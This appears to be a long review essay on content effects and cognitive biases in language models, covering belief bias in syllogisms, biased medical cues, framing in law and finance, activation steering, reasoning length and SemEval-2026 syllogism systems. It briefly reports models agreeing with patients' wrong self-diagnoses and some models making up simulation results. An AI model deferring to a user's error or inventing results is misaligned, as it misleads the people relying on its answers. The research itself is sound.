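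The fields also differ less in OptimismBench than in Basu and Chakraborty's study, where each field calls for a different decision. Every OptimismBench question is about the chance that a plan will succeed, and the health scenarios cover things like exercise and using a phone before bed. OptimismBench has no law, clinical medicine or investment advice, so its small domain effect may not apply to those fields.

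Changing the kind of answer had a much larger effect than changing the domain. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they recommended acting and how strongly they recommended the alternative. GPT-5.4's score went from +10.0 with forecasts to −37.4 with recommendations. A person can reasonably be lukewarm about both options, so these ratings don't have to add up to 100 and the negative score isn't necessarily an error. But the change shows that a bias measured with forecasts may not predict how a model gives advice.

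A model's resistance to bias also depends on which bias is tested. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gave 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variations on 220 scenarios covering eight biases. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with the bias. Gemma 2 27B avoided confirmation bias every time but avoided framing bias only 41% of the time. In *CogBias* (2026), none of the three models tested was the least biased in all four families of bias.

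Some of the answers that Knipper and colleagues count as biased are reasonable. In one example, an electrician and a therapist enter, one wearing overalls and boots and the other dress pants and a shirt, and the model has to say which is the therapist. Choosing the person in dress pants counts as bias, although clothes are real evidence about someone's job. The study doesn't report results by professional field, but its results show why a comparison of fields should test the same bias in each.

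### Medical questions with misleading cues

Medicine has the advantage that its exam questions have accepted answers. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) introduced BiasMedQA, which adds cues for seven biases to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The cues lowered the accuracy of the models available at the time by 10% to 26%.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. The cues changed accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points for the reasoning model o4-mini, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14.4 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 answered 77.5% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 48% for Llama 8B. The cues still affected DeepSeek-V3 more than twice as much, so medical knowledge alone evidently doesn't protect a model from them.

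A mistaken patient can also mislead models. In the simulated consultations in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, patients' wrong self-diagnoses lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 7 to 9 points and that of GPT-3.5-Turbo by 39. When GPT-3.5-Turbo made an error, it agreed with the patient's wrong diagnosis 81% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

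Exam questions with added cues also miss biases that a model introduces itself. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, from July 2026, describes cases that unfold over several rounds. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from a patient's medicines that the patient's immune system was weak, but assumed the cause was HIV, although nobody had suggested it. It then fixed on a cancer associated with HIV and missed the more likely diagnosis, a relapsed lymphoma.

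Mekky and colleagues compared eight models across nine fields and concluded that bias does not transfer predictably between them. GPT-4.1, for instance, had a fairness score of 0.77 out of 1 for film recommendations and 0.10 on one of two mental health tasks. It scored 0.65 on the other, so the field alone can't explain the differences. The measures also varied, from gaps in accuracy to the overlap between lists of films. On one task Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, and the refusals counted as unfairness. A single fairness score therefore can't replace tests in each application, though the subject matter may not have caused the differences.

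### Law and general reasoning

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, used the same kind of manipulation in law, finance and medicine by naming either the right answer or a wrong one in the question. They tested nine open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families, without letting them reason first. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 55% to 62% when the question named no answer, 70% to 90% when it named the right one and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. In the yes-or-no format, which had more than 54 versions of each case, no model got every version of even one case right.

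Kim and colleagues combined the results for the three fields, so we can't tell from their results whether law is more vulnerable than medicine. They tested robotics separately, with GPT-4.1 mini controlling a simulated household robot. The robot completed 55% of the average task when the instruction gave a fitting purpose, such as decorating a room, and 52% when it gave a misleading one, such as clearing the table. The effect was in the same direction as in the other fields, but its size isn't comparable because the model and the measure were different.

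Some of the legal answers are also debatable. In one case, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a chain and asks which office to name. The benchmark's correct category is "courts", and "consumer" counts as wrong. But the benchmark's definition of consumer problems includes small claims about the quality of service, so a lawyer could defend either answer. The models' errors were concentrated in particular cases, perhaps because those cases were hard or because more than one answer was reasonable.

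In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models' legal skill is related to their general rationality. They tested six older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3, on 1,000 bar exam questions and 240 reasoning problems, such as Wason's card task and questions about base rates. The correlations between each model's legal and rationality scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the two abilities are disconnected.

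These correlations can't support that conclusion. They compare scores within each model and, judging by the significance figures, use only about seven pairs of scores per model, probably one for each of the seven legal subjects. There is no obvious reason for a model's score on contracts to match its score on a particular set of puzzles. It makes more sense to compare scores across models. The published averages for the six models have a correlation of about 0.83, which suggests that models that are better at law are also more rational. With only six models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.98. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that legal training improves general reasoning, since larger models tend to be better at both.

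### Separating content from difficulty and discretion

Bias can differ between fields because of their content, the difficulty of the problems or how much discretion the answer allows. Difficulty can increase or reduce the measured bias. Verdicts are easier to flip in close cases, but a model that gets most answers wrong may show little bias. Mekky and colleagues tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found the smallest differences between demographic groups in the Llama models, which were also by far the worst at the task.

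Models have more room for bias when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. In a control test, Cho and Koshiyama stated the relevant probability in the scenario, and the bias disappeared in every model. But that test was also much easier, since the models only had to repeat or calculate a number.

Finance often leaves a lot of discretion. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, September 2026) had 12 open-weight models rate company filings from −1 (bad for investors) to +1 (good). The models were supposed to read the evidence neutrally, whatever investor role they were assigned. Yet the four roles used for the main results, such as short seller and risk manager, moved the rating by 0.20 on average. About 69% of that effect remained when every role saw the same passages. Unlike an analyst's rating, an assigned role provides no information about the company, so this is better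 evidence of bias than the JP Morgan example. But the effect ranged from 0.02 for one Gemma 4 model to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, so even within finance its size depends heavily on the model.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of content. That requires setting the same problem in several fields while keeping the numbers, answer options and irrelevant details the same. Dong and colleagues varied the story this way in their lottery task and found it made little difference, but they didn't choose the stories to represent professions.

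The earlier problem about a medical test would work well because its rates could also describe a bank's alarm for fraudulent payments or a search program that finds relevant legal documents. The chance that an item was correctly flagged would still be about 8%. The experimenter could add a file number ending in 85 to each version and measure how much it raises the model's estimate. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict would reveal small shifts, and a version without the file number would show whether the problem was already harder in one field. Each field would need several stories, because any one might be unusual. Leaving out the rates would show how much the bias grows when the model has to use its own judgment.

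## Where content effects come from in a language model

A model that accepts a bad argument because its conclusion is true could be failing for several reasons. Its training text may have contained few arguments with such unusual content. It may represent "valid" and "true" in nearly the same way. Or it may not detect that the argument has the same form as one it can judge correctly.

These explanations make different predictions. If rarity is the cause, unusual wording should hurt performance even when it is unrelated to plausibility. If the two concepts overlap inside the network, changing one should change judgments about the other. If the model misses the shared form, showing it the right method should help.

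### Rare text

In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if probability has no bearing on the task. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable. A year later they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on unusual variants of common tasks, but was still more accurate with probable text.

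Renaming the variables in a mathematical problem is another way to make its text unusual. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) did this with 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem concerns a buoy of volume $V=\tfrac{5}{3}\pi r^2h$. In one version, $V$, $r$ and $h$ become "volume", "radius" and "altitude". Other versions use unrelated nouns such as "calendar", misleading names such as "surfacearea" for the volume, or garbled strings such as "mnbvcxza". A final version changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. These are the percentages solved by the three most accurate of the 18 models in the main study, all from 2025:

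| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 | 60.1 | 51.5 |
| Descriptive names | 75.2 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Unrelated nouns | 74.3 | 56.6 | 47.6 |
| Misleading names | 72.8 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| Garbled names | 72.9 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| New setting, same plan | 63.5 | 45.5 | 38.6 |

New names lowered these models' scores by less than 6 points, even when the names were gibberish. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored about 12 points lower with garbled names, but that result comes from only 85 problems.

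Hao and colleagues also report that the typical model missed 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. This mostly reflects inconsistency between attempts. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points on average, so the models must have offset most of these failures by solving renamed problems whose originals they had missed.

Word frequency also explains little about which everyday questions models get wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that people and models tend to miss the same questions. This overlap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how common each question's three-word sequences were and how predictable its text was to GPT-2, an early language model.

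These tests cover only some kinds of rarity. A problem with strange variable names can still call for a very common method, and counts of word sequences don't show how often a model has seen a particular kind of argument.

### Overlap between "valid" and "true"

The valid arguments people write down usually have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model may rarely see a valid argument for something false, and so learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same thing. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) suggest this explanation in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They did not examine training data, but looked for overlap between validity and truth inside ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

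A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Bertolazzi and colleagues used these numbers as follows:

1. They asked a model whether each of a set of syllogisms was valid. The syllogisms were about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines, and half had true conclusions.
2. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. They averaged these separately for the arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, then subtracted one average from the other: $v_{\text{validity}}=\mu_{\text{valid}}-\mu_{\text{invalid}}$.
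3. They did the same for single statements that the model called true or false, which gave a direction for plausibility.
4. They measured how closely the two directions align.

The measure in the last step is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the two models that the paper examines most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between validity and plausibility was between 0.48 and 0.64. Validity's similarity to two control distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and broader versus narrower categories, was much lower, between −0.17 and 0.13.

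To test whether the overlap affects answers, the researchers added the plausibility direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was judging validity. This technique is called activation steering. In nine of the ten models, steering in at least one layer reversed more than three quarters of the validity judgments. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

Models with more overlap also tended to show more belief bias, again measured by how much more often they answered "valid" when the conclusion was plausible. Each extra 0.1 of similarity went with about 6 more points of bias, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 10.

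Part of that relationship may come from the method. The groups in step 2 depend on the model's answers, which are biased. By my calculation from the published accuracies, about two thirds of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with fewer than two fifths of those it classified as invalid. Subtracting the averages therefore captures some plausibility along with validity, and more plausibility when the model is more biased.

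This can't explain most of the overlap, though. When the models reasoned step by step, plausibility influenced their answers much less (Qwen3-14B's bias fell from 21 points to about 2), yet the overlap was about as large as before. This also means that the overlap alone isn't enough to produce a strong bias.

The shared direction might represent something simpler, such as approval. "Valid" and "true" both endorse what the model has just read, whereas "harmless" doesn't endorse a claim and "broader" doesn't endorse anything. A better control would be to ask the model whether a sum is correct. If the direction for correctness overlapped with the one for validity as strongly as the direction for truth does, the models' bias would look more like the general readiness to say "valid" that many psychologists see in people.

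Bertolazzi and colleagues also used steering to reduce the bias. They subtracted the model's average activations on the true-or-false task from its average activations on the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well steering worked there, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new problems. The added vector may simply cue the model to judge validity rather than truth.

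In 2025, Marco Valentino and colleagues compared activations that led to correct answers with activations that led to answers biased by content, then steered models toward the first group. Bertolazzi and colleagues call this method effective but point out that it doesn't explain why the bias exists. Bertolazzi's own method starts from a proposed explanation, but its success doesn't show how training produced the overlap.

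### Failing to recognize the same problem

A model might have learned the right method and still not recognize that a problem calls for it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* that the way a problem is written determines which knowledge a model uses. They generated 100 logic circuits, each with five or six inputs and a dozen or more gates such as AND and OR. The task was to work out how many outputs would change if one input flipped.

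The team wrote each problem in 15 notations. Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, solved all the problems written as Boolean formulas, 89% of those in English, 28% of those written as matrices and 13% of those written as signal traces. To test whether the model represented the same circuit similarly in different notations, the researchers averaged its final-layer activations over all the tokens in each problem. The averages formed 15 tight clusters, one for each notation, and notation explained 96.8% of the variance.

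That number reveals less than it seems to, because notation explained even more of the variance, 97.8%, at the input layer, before the model had done any reasoning. An average over all the tokens largely reflects which symbols are in the input. The Boolean formulas also formed their own cluster, and the model solved every one, so separate clusters don't prevent correct answers. A better test would subtract each notation's average and check whether the remaining activations for the same circuit match across notations.

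The notations may also not be equally informative. GPT-5-chat scored between 20% and 22% on each of its four worst notations, including the signal trace. Scores this similar could mean the model kept giving the same default answer because it couldn't work out how the gates were connected. The study varied the notation and not the subject, so it provides little evidence about content effects.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) varied the scientific field instead. Their benchmark, *ISOSCI*, has 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair come from different sciences but are meant to require the same steps. In one pair, a liquid flows through a pipe that widens from 2 to 3 cm, and a gas diffuses through a membrane whose area grows from 4 to 6 cm². They compared five reasoning models or settings with standard counterparts. For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they turned reasoning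 on and off in the same model. All the models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

Across the five comparisons, reasoning led to a newly correct answer in 69 pairs, but in 63 of them only one of the two problems improved. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that a better grasp of the steps the two problems share should have helped with both, so they conclude that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts about a particular science.

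But gains that are mostly luck would also rarely fall on both problems in a pair. Turning on reasoning gave Qwen3-32B 21 newly correct answers and 20 newly wrong ones, and gave Gemini 8 and 9, respectively. If the gains in each comparison had been distributed at random, I would expect both problems to improve in about 2 pairs, but both improved in 6.

The pairs also don't always match. The pipe problem gives diameters, so the solver has to square their ratio, while the membrane problem gives the areas directly. In the wider study, 23% of requests returned no usable answer.

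In the last row of the Putnam table, o3's score fell by about 13 points when the problems were moved to a new setting, far more than with any change of names. Some of this drop may reflect harder problems rather than a failure to carry a method into the new setting. The rewrites have different answers from the originals, so they aren't equivalent problems, and some are clearly harder. For example, the answer to the original buoy problem is a simple ratio, while the rewrite requires finding the root of a cubic equation.

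Hao and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare the difficulty of the two problems in each pair without telling it which was the original. It judged 537 pairs equally hard. On those pairs, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a loss of about 16% of the original score, compared with an average loss of about 35% across all the problems. Extra difficulty therefore seems to explain a large part of the drop, but not all of it.

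The researchers also gave four models the opening of an expert solution to renamed or rewritten problems that the models had failed. This should have helped if a model had failed only because it didn't see which method to use. The models then solved some of the renamed problems, but the excerpt had no statistically significant effect on the rewritten ones. It stopped at the first equation, so it may not have revealed enough of the method.

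### Pretraining and fine-tuning

It is also unclear at which stage of training these biases arise. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the stages by swapping fine-tuning data between two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model had its own collection of example instructions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned both models on both collections, using three random seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

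If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models that share those data should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, models that started from the same base should be more alike. The researchers compared the two groupings with several measures, including the silhouette score:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and $b$ is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data, but the base-model groups still overlapped heavily.

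Fine-tuning still greatly affected the strength of the biases. The next table shows bias scores for the two base models and their original fine-tuned versions. Positive scores mean answers moved in the direction the bias predicts, and the maximum is 1. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
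| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models showed almost no bias, but base models are also bad at answering questions, which could hide a bias they already have. Itzhak and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies that fine-tuning brings out. Their evidence is that after the swap, most OLMo-based models kept negative scores on the first two biases, and most T5-based models kept positive ones.

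The design probably favored pretraining as the explanation to some extent. The two models have different architectures, so similarities between models with the same base may come from the architecture rather than the pretraining text. To save computing power, the researchers also trained a relatively small set of added parameters and cut one collection from 15 million examples to 350,000. They found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so these shortcuts are less likely to explain it.

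The swap covered only instruction data, but today's reasoning models also go through extensive reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 models suggests that later training can matter a lot.

### Whether people and models share a mechanism

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models make similar mistakes because both rely on pattern matching. In their account, the details of a situation prompt an answer that fits similar situations, without any abstract model of how the situation works. They gave 433 everyday questions to 142 people and 46 models. After reading "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove," for example, respondents chose whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

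People answered 71% of the questions correctly. Gemma 4 12B, whose answers were most like theirs, got 61%. Its average results across question types closely followed people's (correlation 0.89). Small details affected both people and the model. For example, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

The researchers then examined the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. They changed either a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, or one that should, such as replacing "north" with "south". They then copied one head's output from the changed question into the original to see which kind of change that head responded to. Switching off the heads that responded most to irrelevant details made the model's answers much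 less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the relevant relations had less effect, even less than switching off heads at random.

This shows that the model needs information about content to answer as people do, but it doesn't show that pattern matching is all it does. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and removing them also lowered accuracy. A system that used an abstract model of the scene would still have to identify the objects in it, so removing early heads could disrupt its reasoning too.

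Some of the human answers may not be mistakes, either. If someone mentions stew and then says that Ali turned on the stove, it is natural to assume that the stew is about to be heated. When nearly everybody gives the same "wrong" answer, they may have understood the story differently from the researchers. People who missed a question were also likely to miss it again, as we would expect if they had settled on a different reading. Errors on the direction questions are harder to explain this way. Turning around doesn't change whether something is north of you, but people did better when it was a distant place like Chicago than when it was a nearby object like a painting.

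The most accurate models differ most clearly from people. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%. Both did better than people, and their answers were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models may have learned, perhaps in later training, to form abstractions better suited to the task, but they couldn't examine the models' internal workings. The older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested also differed from people, for example in showing less matching bias on the card task.

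Similar answers can also come from different mechanisms, because a model could learn common assumptions about stew and stoves from human writing. The pattern-matching account fits the weaker models in the study fairly well but is less convincing for the strongest models, which avoid many of the mistakes it was meant to explain.

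## Whether longer reasoning or rewriting the problem helps

There are two ways to weaken a story's influence without retraining the model. A user can have the model reason for longer, in the hope that it will identify the irrelevant details, or rewrite the problem to remove them.

According to dual-process theories in psychology, fast, intuitive thinking causes many human biases, and slower deliberation can correct them. If language models work in a similar way, longer reasoning should make them less biased.

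### Longer reasoning about open-ended decisions

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction in October 2026 with 30 short vignettes about managers' decisions. There were five for each of six biases: anchoring (being drawn toward a number that happens to come up), framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of past investment), availability (overrating what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias. Each vignette had one version with the biasing detail and one without, and models answered on a numbered scale. The bias score is

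$$s = k\cdot\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the detail, and $n$ is the number of points on the scale. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction people's answers usually do. If an anchor moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

The seven models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, came from four developers and are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens and counted how many each model used. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit and averaged between 1,300 and 1,600.

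Bias did not reliably fall as the models reasoned more. The reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 larger in absolute value than those of their non-reasoning counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans, with an average score of 0.163, but framing effects went in the opposite direction, averaging −0.336. Loss aversion, escalation and confirmation bias also leaned opposite to the human direction in every model, but five vignettes per bias were too few to establish those reversals.

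Kraishan notes that someone who maximized expected value would also show a reversal on the loss aversion vignettes. If so, the two versions must differ in something that matters, and a model that calculates better will be scored as more biased. Loss aversion had the largest average score, −0.586, and makes up at least a third of the average size of all the scores, so the overall comparison may count some good reasoning as bias.

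The framing reversal also needs checking on other problems, because the researchers who created these vignettes found that models were biased in the same direction as humans. Some vignettes require the scorer to flip the answer scale, and a mistake in that step could make every model's bias look reversed. The study provides little evidence about long reasoning, since GPT-5.1 wrote only about one paragraph.

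Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, and the drop was just short of statistically significant.

Anchoring may be weaker in newer models, at least on factual questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, showed models a number that supposedly came from a random number generator, then asked them to estimate a quantity. The estimates from GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved only slightly toward the number, while those from the much smaller Qwen3 8B followed it almost completely. But GPT-6.1-sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the anchor had little chance to affect its estimates.

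### Longer reasoning with a method to follow

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) reported a much larger benefit from reasoning. Its task uses default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. A model might read that a Kitylu is normally Deraw and that Atool is a Kitylu, and conclude that Atool is Deraw. Later messages support the conclusion, overturn it or have no bearing on it, and the model answers again after each one. The words are invented, so the model's knowledge of the world can't help or mislead it.

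Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias as accuracy on messages that supported the model's current answer, minus accuracy on messages that overturned it. For Qwen3-32B, this difference was 67 percentage points without extended reasoning and less than 1 point with it.

However, GPT-5-mini, the only other reasoning model in the study, also had a gap of 67 points. It labeled 95% of the overturning messages as weakening the conclusion but changed its answer only 20% of the time. It may have treated them as weakening the conclusion, but not enough to overturn it. GPT-5-mini had no gap on a related task about categories and subcategories. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of only 9 points on the default rules without reasoning, so reasoning wasn't always necessary for a small gap.

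The clearest gains came in tests of Bayesian updating from October 2026. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify a protein from a series of measurements. They invented the eight protein classes and the six possible experiments, and the prompt gave the starting probabilities and exact distributions. Bayes' rule therefore determined the correct probabilities after each measurement. To compare these with the model's probabilities, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

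$$D=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the protein classes, $p$ is the correct probability and $q$ is the model's. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match, and it becomes large if the model gives a probability near 0 to a class that is still likely.

Without reasoning, all five open-weight models strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few measurements. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. The three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answers when they used it, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

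In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the solver has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but performed poorly when it couldn't run code. Models without the ability to run code sometimes made up simulation results. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

Reasoning ability did not keep models consistent across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers fit together. For example, someone who gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. When the questions came in separate chats, more than half the sets of answers were inconsistent for nearly every model and type of inconsistency. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10%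 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This matters for content effects because a model in ordinary use is given only one version of a problem and can't compare its answers across versions.

Reasoning seems to help most when the prompt contains everything needed for the answer and the model knows a method for finding it. Bayesian updating and syllogisms meet both conditions, and step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced Qwen3-14B's belief bias on syllogisms in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study. In Kraishan's vignettes, no calculation gives the right estimate, so a model can reason at length and still start from the anchor. GPT-5-mini's result shows that having all the necessary information in the prompt isn't always enough.

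The amount of reasoning may also explain the difference. The models in the Bayesian tests often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer, far more than most of Kraishan's models used in total. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the same model a base-rate problem with and without the rates and comparing its errors at similar reasoning lengths.

### Percentages and counts

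Rewriting can help people with base rates. Suppose 10% of machine parts have a crack, and a scanner flags 80% of cracked parts and 5% of sound ones. To find the chance that a flagged part has a crack, the solver needs Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.80\times0.10}{0.80\times0.10+0.05\times0.90}=\frac{0.08}{0.125}=64\%$$

Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts from a single group. Out of 1,000 parts, 100 have a crack, and the scanner flags 80 of those. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound parts. So 80 of the 125 flagged parts have a crack, which is again 64%.

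People often neglect the base rate when they see percentages. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people do better with natural frequencies. These counts also complete part of the calculation. In a batch of 100 cracked parts and 900 sound ones, the numbers 80 and 45 already take the base rate into account. "80 out of every 100 cracked parts and 5 out of every 100 sound ones" also uses counts, but the reader still has to apply the base rate.

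In November 2026, Jhang tried both formats on models that included GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3 8B. In a preliminary round, every model's direct answers were so close to the correct probabilities that Jhang dropped the planned tests of natural frequencies. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one answer increased Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 1 percentage point.

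These problems set out the rates clearly. When Jhang put the rates into prose stories, older and smaller models did much worse. On four such problems, GPT-4o-mini was off by 11 points on average and Qwen3 8B by 30. Telling GPT-4o-mini to focus on how the evidence should change the starting probability reduced its error to 6 points. Qwen3 8B had done well when the rates were set out clearly, so its difficulty may have been finding and combining the numbers in the story, though four problems are too few to be sure.

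### Translating syllogisms for a program to judge

Syllogisms can be rewritten more radically, because their validity depends only on their form. SemEval ran its Task 11 competition in January and February 2026 to encourage systems that judge validity regardless of content. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises or included arguments in 11 more languages.

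Several teams had a language model translate each argument and a conventional program judge it. The system in Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, works in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash identifies the three categories in the argument and calls them A, B and C.
2. It rewrites each sentence in a standard form, such as "All B are A" or "Some C are not B".
3. A program identifies the pattern of the argument and looks it up in a list of valid ones.

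This system judged every English test item correctly. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score with a similar method.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system in which a small model, Qwen3 4B, translates each problem into logical formulas, and a program called a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. For example, the model turns "every bird is an animal" into a formula like $\forall x\,(\text{bird}(x)\rightarrow\text{animal}(x))$. On practice items, accuracy was 84% when the model judged the original text, 96% when the prover judged the formulas, and 79% when the model judged the formulas itself. Translating the problem into symbols therefore didn't help this model without the prover, perhaps because words like "bird" kept much of the content in the formulas.

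Translation is the weak point of this approach. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), a similar program judged 98% of invalid arguments correctly but only 52% of valid ones. Translation errors usually make a valid argument invalid, but they tend to leave an invalid one invalid. One premise stated that there are no humans that are not made of glass, which means that all humans are made of glass, but the model translated it as "no humans are made of glass".

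Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used the program only when five language-model classifiers split three to two. The program overruled the majority 30 times, 19 of them correctly.

Other teams changed the training instead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned a model on syllogisms that used placeholders rather than real things. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a score of 27.8 for small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation.

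### What the competition's score measures

The competition divides the arguments into four groups by validity and plausibility. Write $A_{VP}$ and $A_{VN}$ for the percentages of valid arguments that a system judges correctly when they are plausible and not plausible, and $A_{IP}$ and $A_{IN}$ for the same percentages of invalid arguments. The content effect is the average of four differences:

$$CE=\tfrac14\big(|A_{VP}-A_{VN}|+|A_{IP}-A_{IN}|+|A_{VP}-A_{IP}|+|A_{VN}-A_{IN}|\big)$$

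The final score reduces the overall accuracy according to the size of this effect:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+CE)}$$

With 95% accuracy and no content effect, the score is 95. With the same accuracy and an effect of 3, it is $95/(1+\ln 4)$, or about 40. A system that got exactly half of each group right would score higher, at 50.

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
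|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, with fixed rules | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone, in the same study | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Li and colleagues, trained with placeholders | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo, with a tiebreaker | 94.3% | 2.9 | 41.9 |
| *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, with a prover | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |
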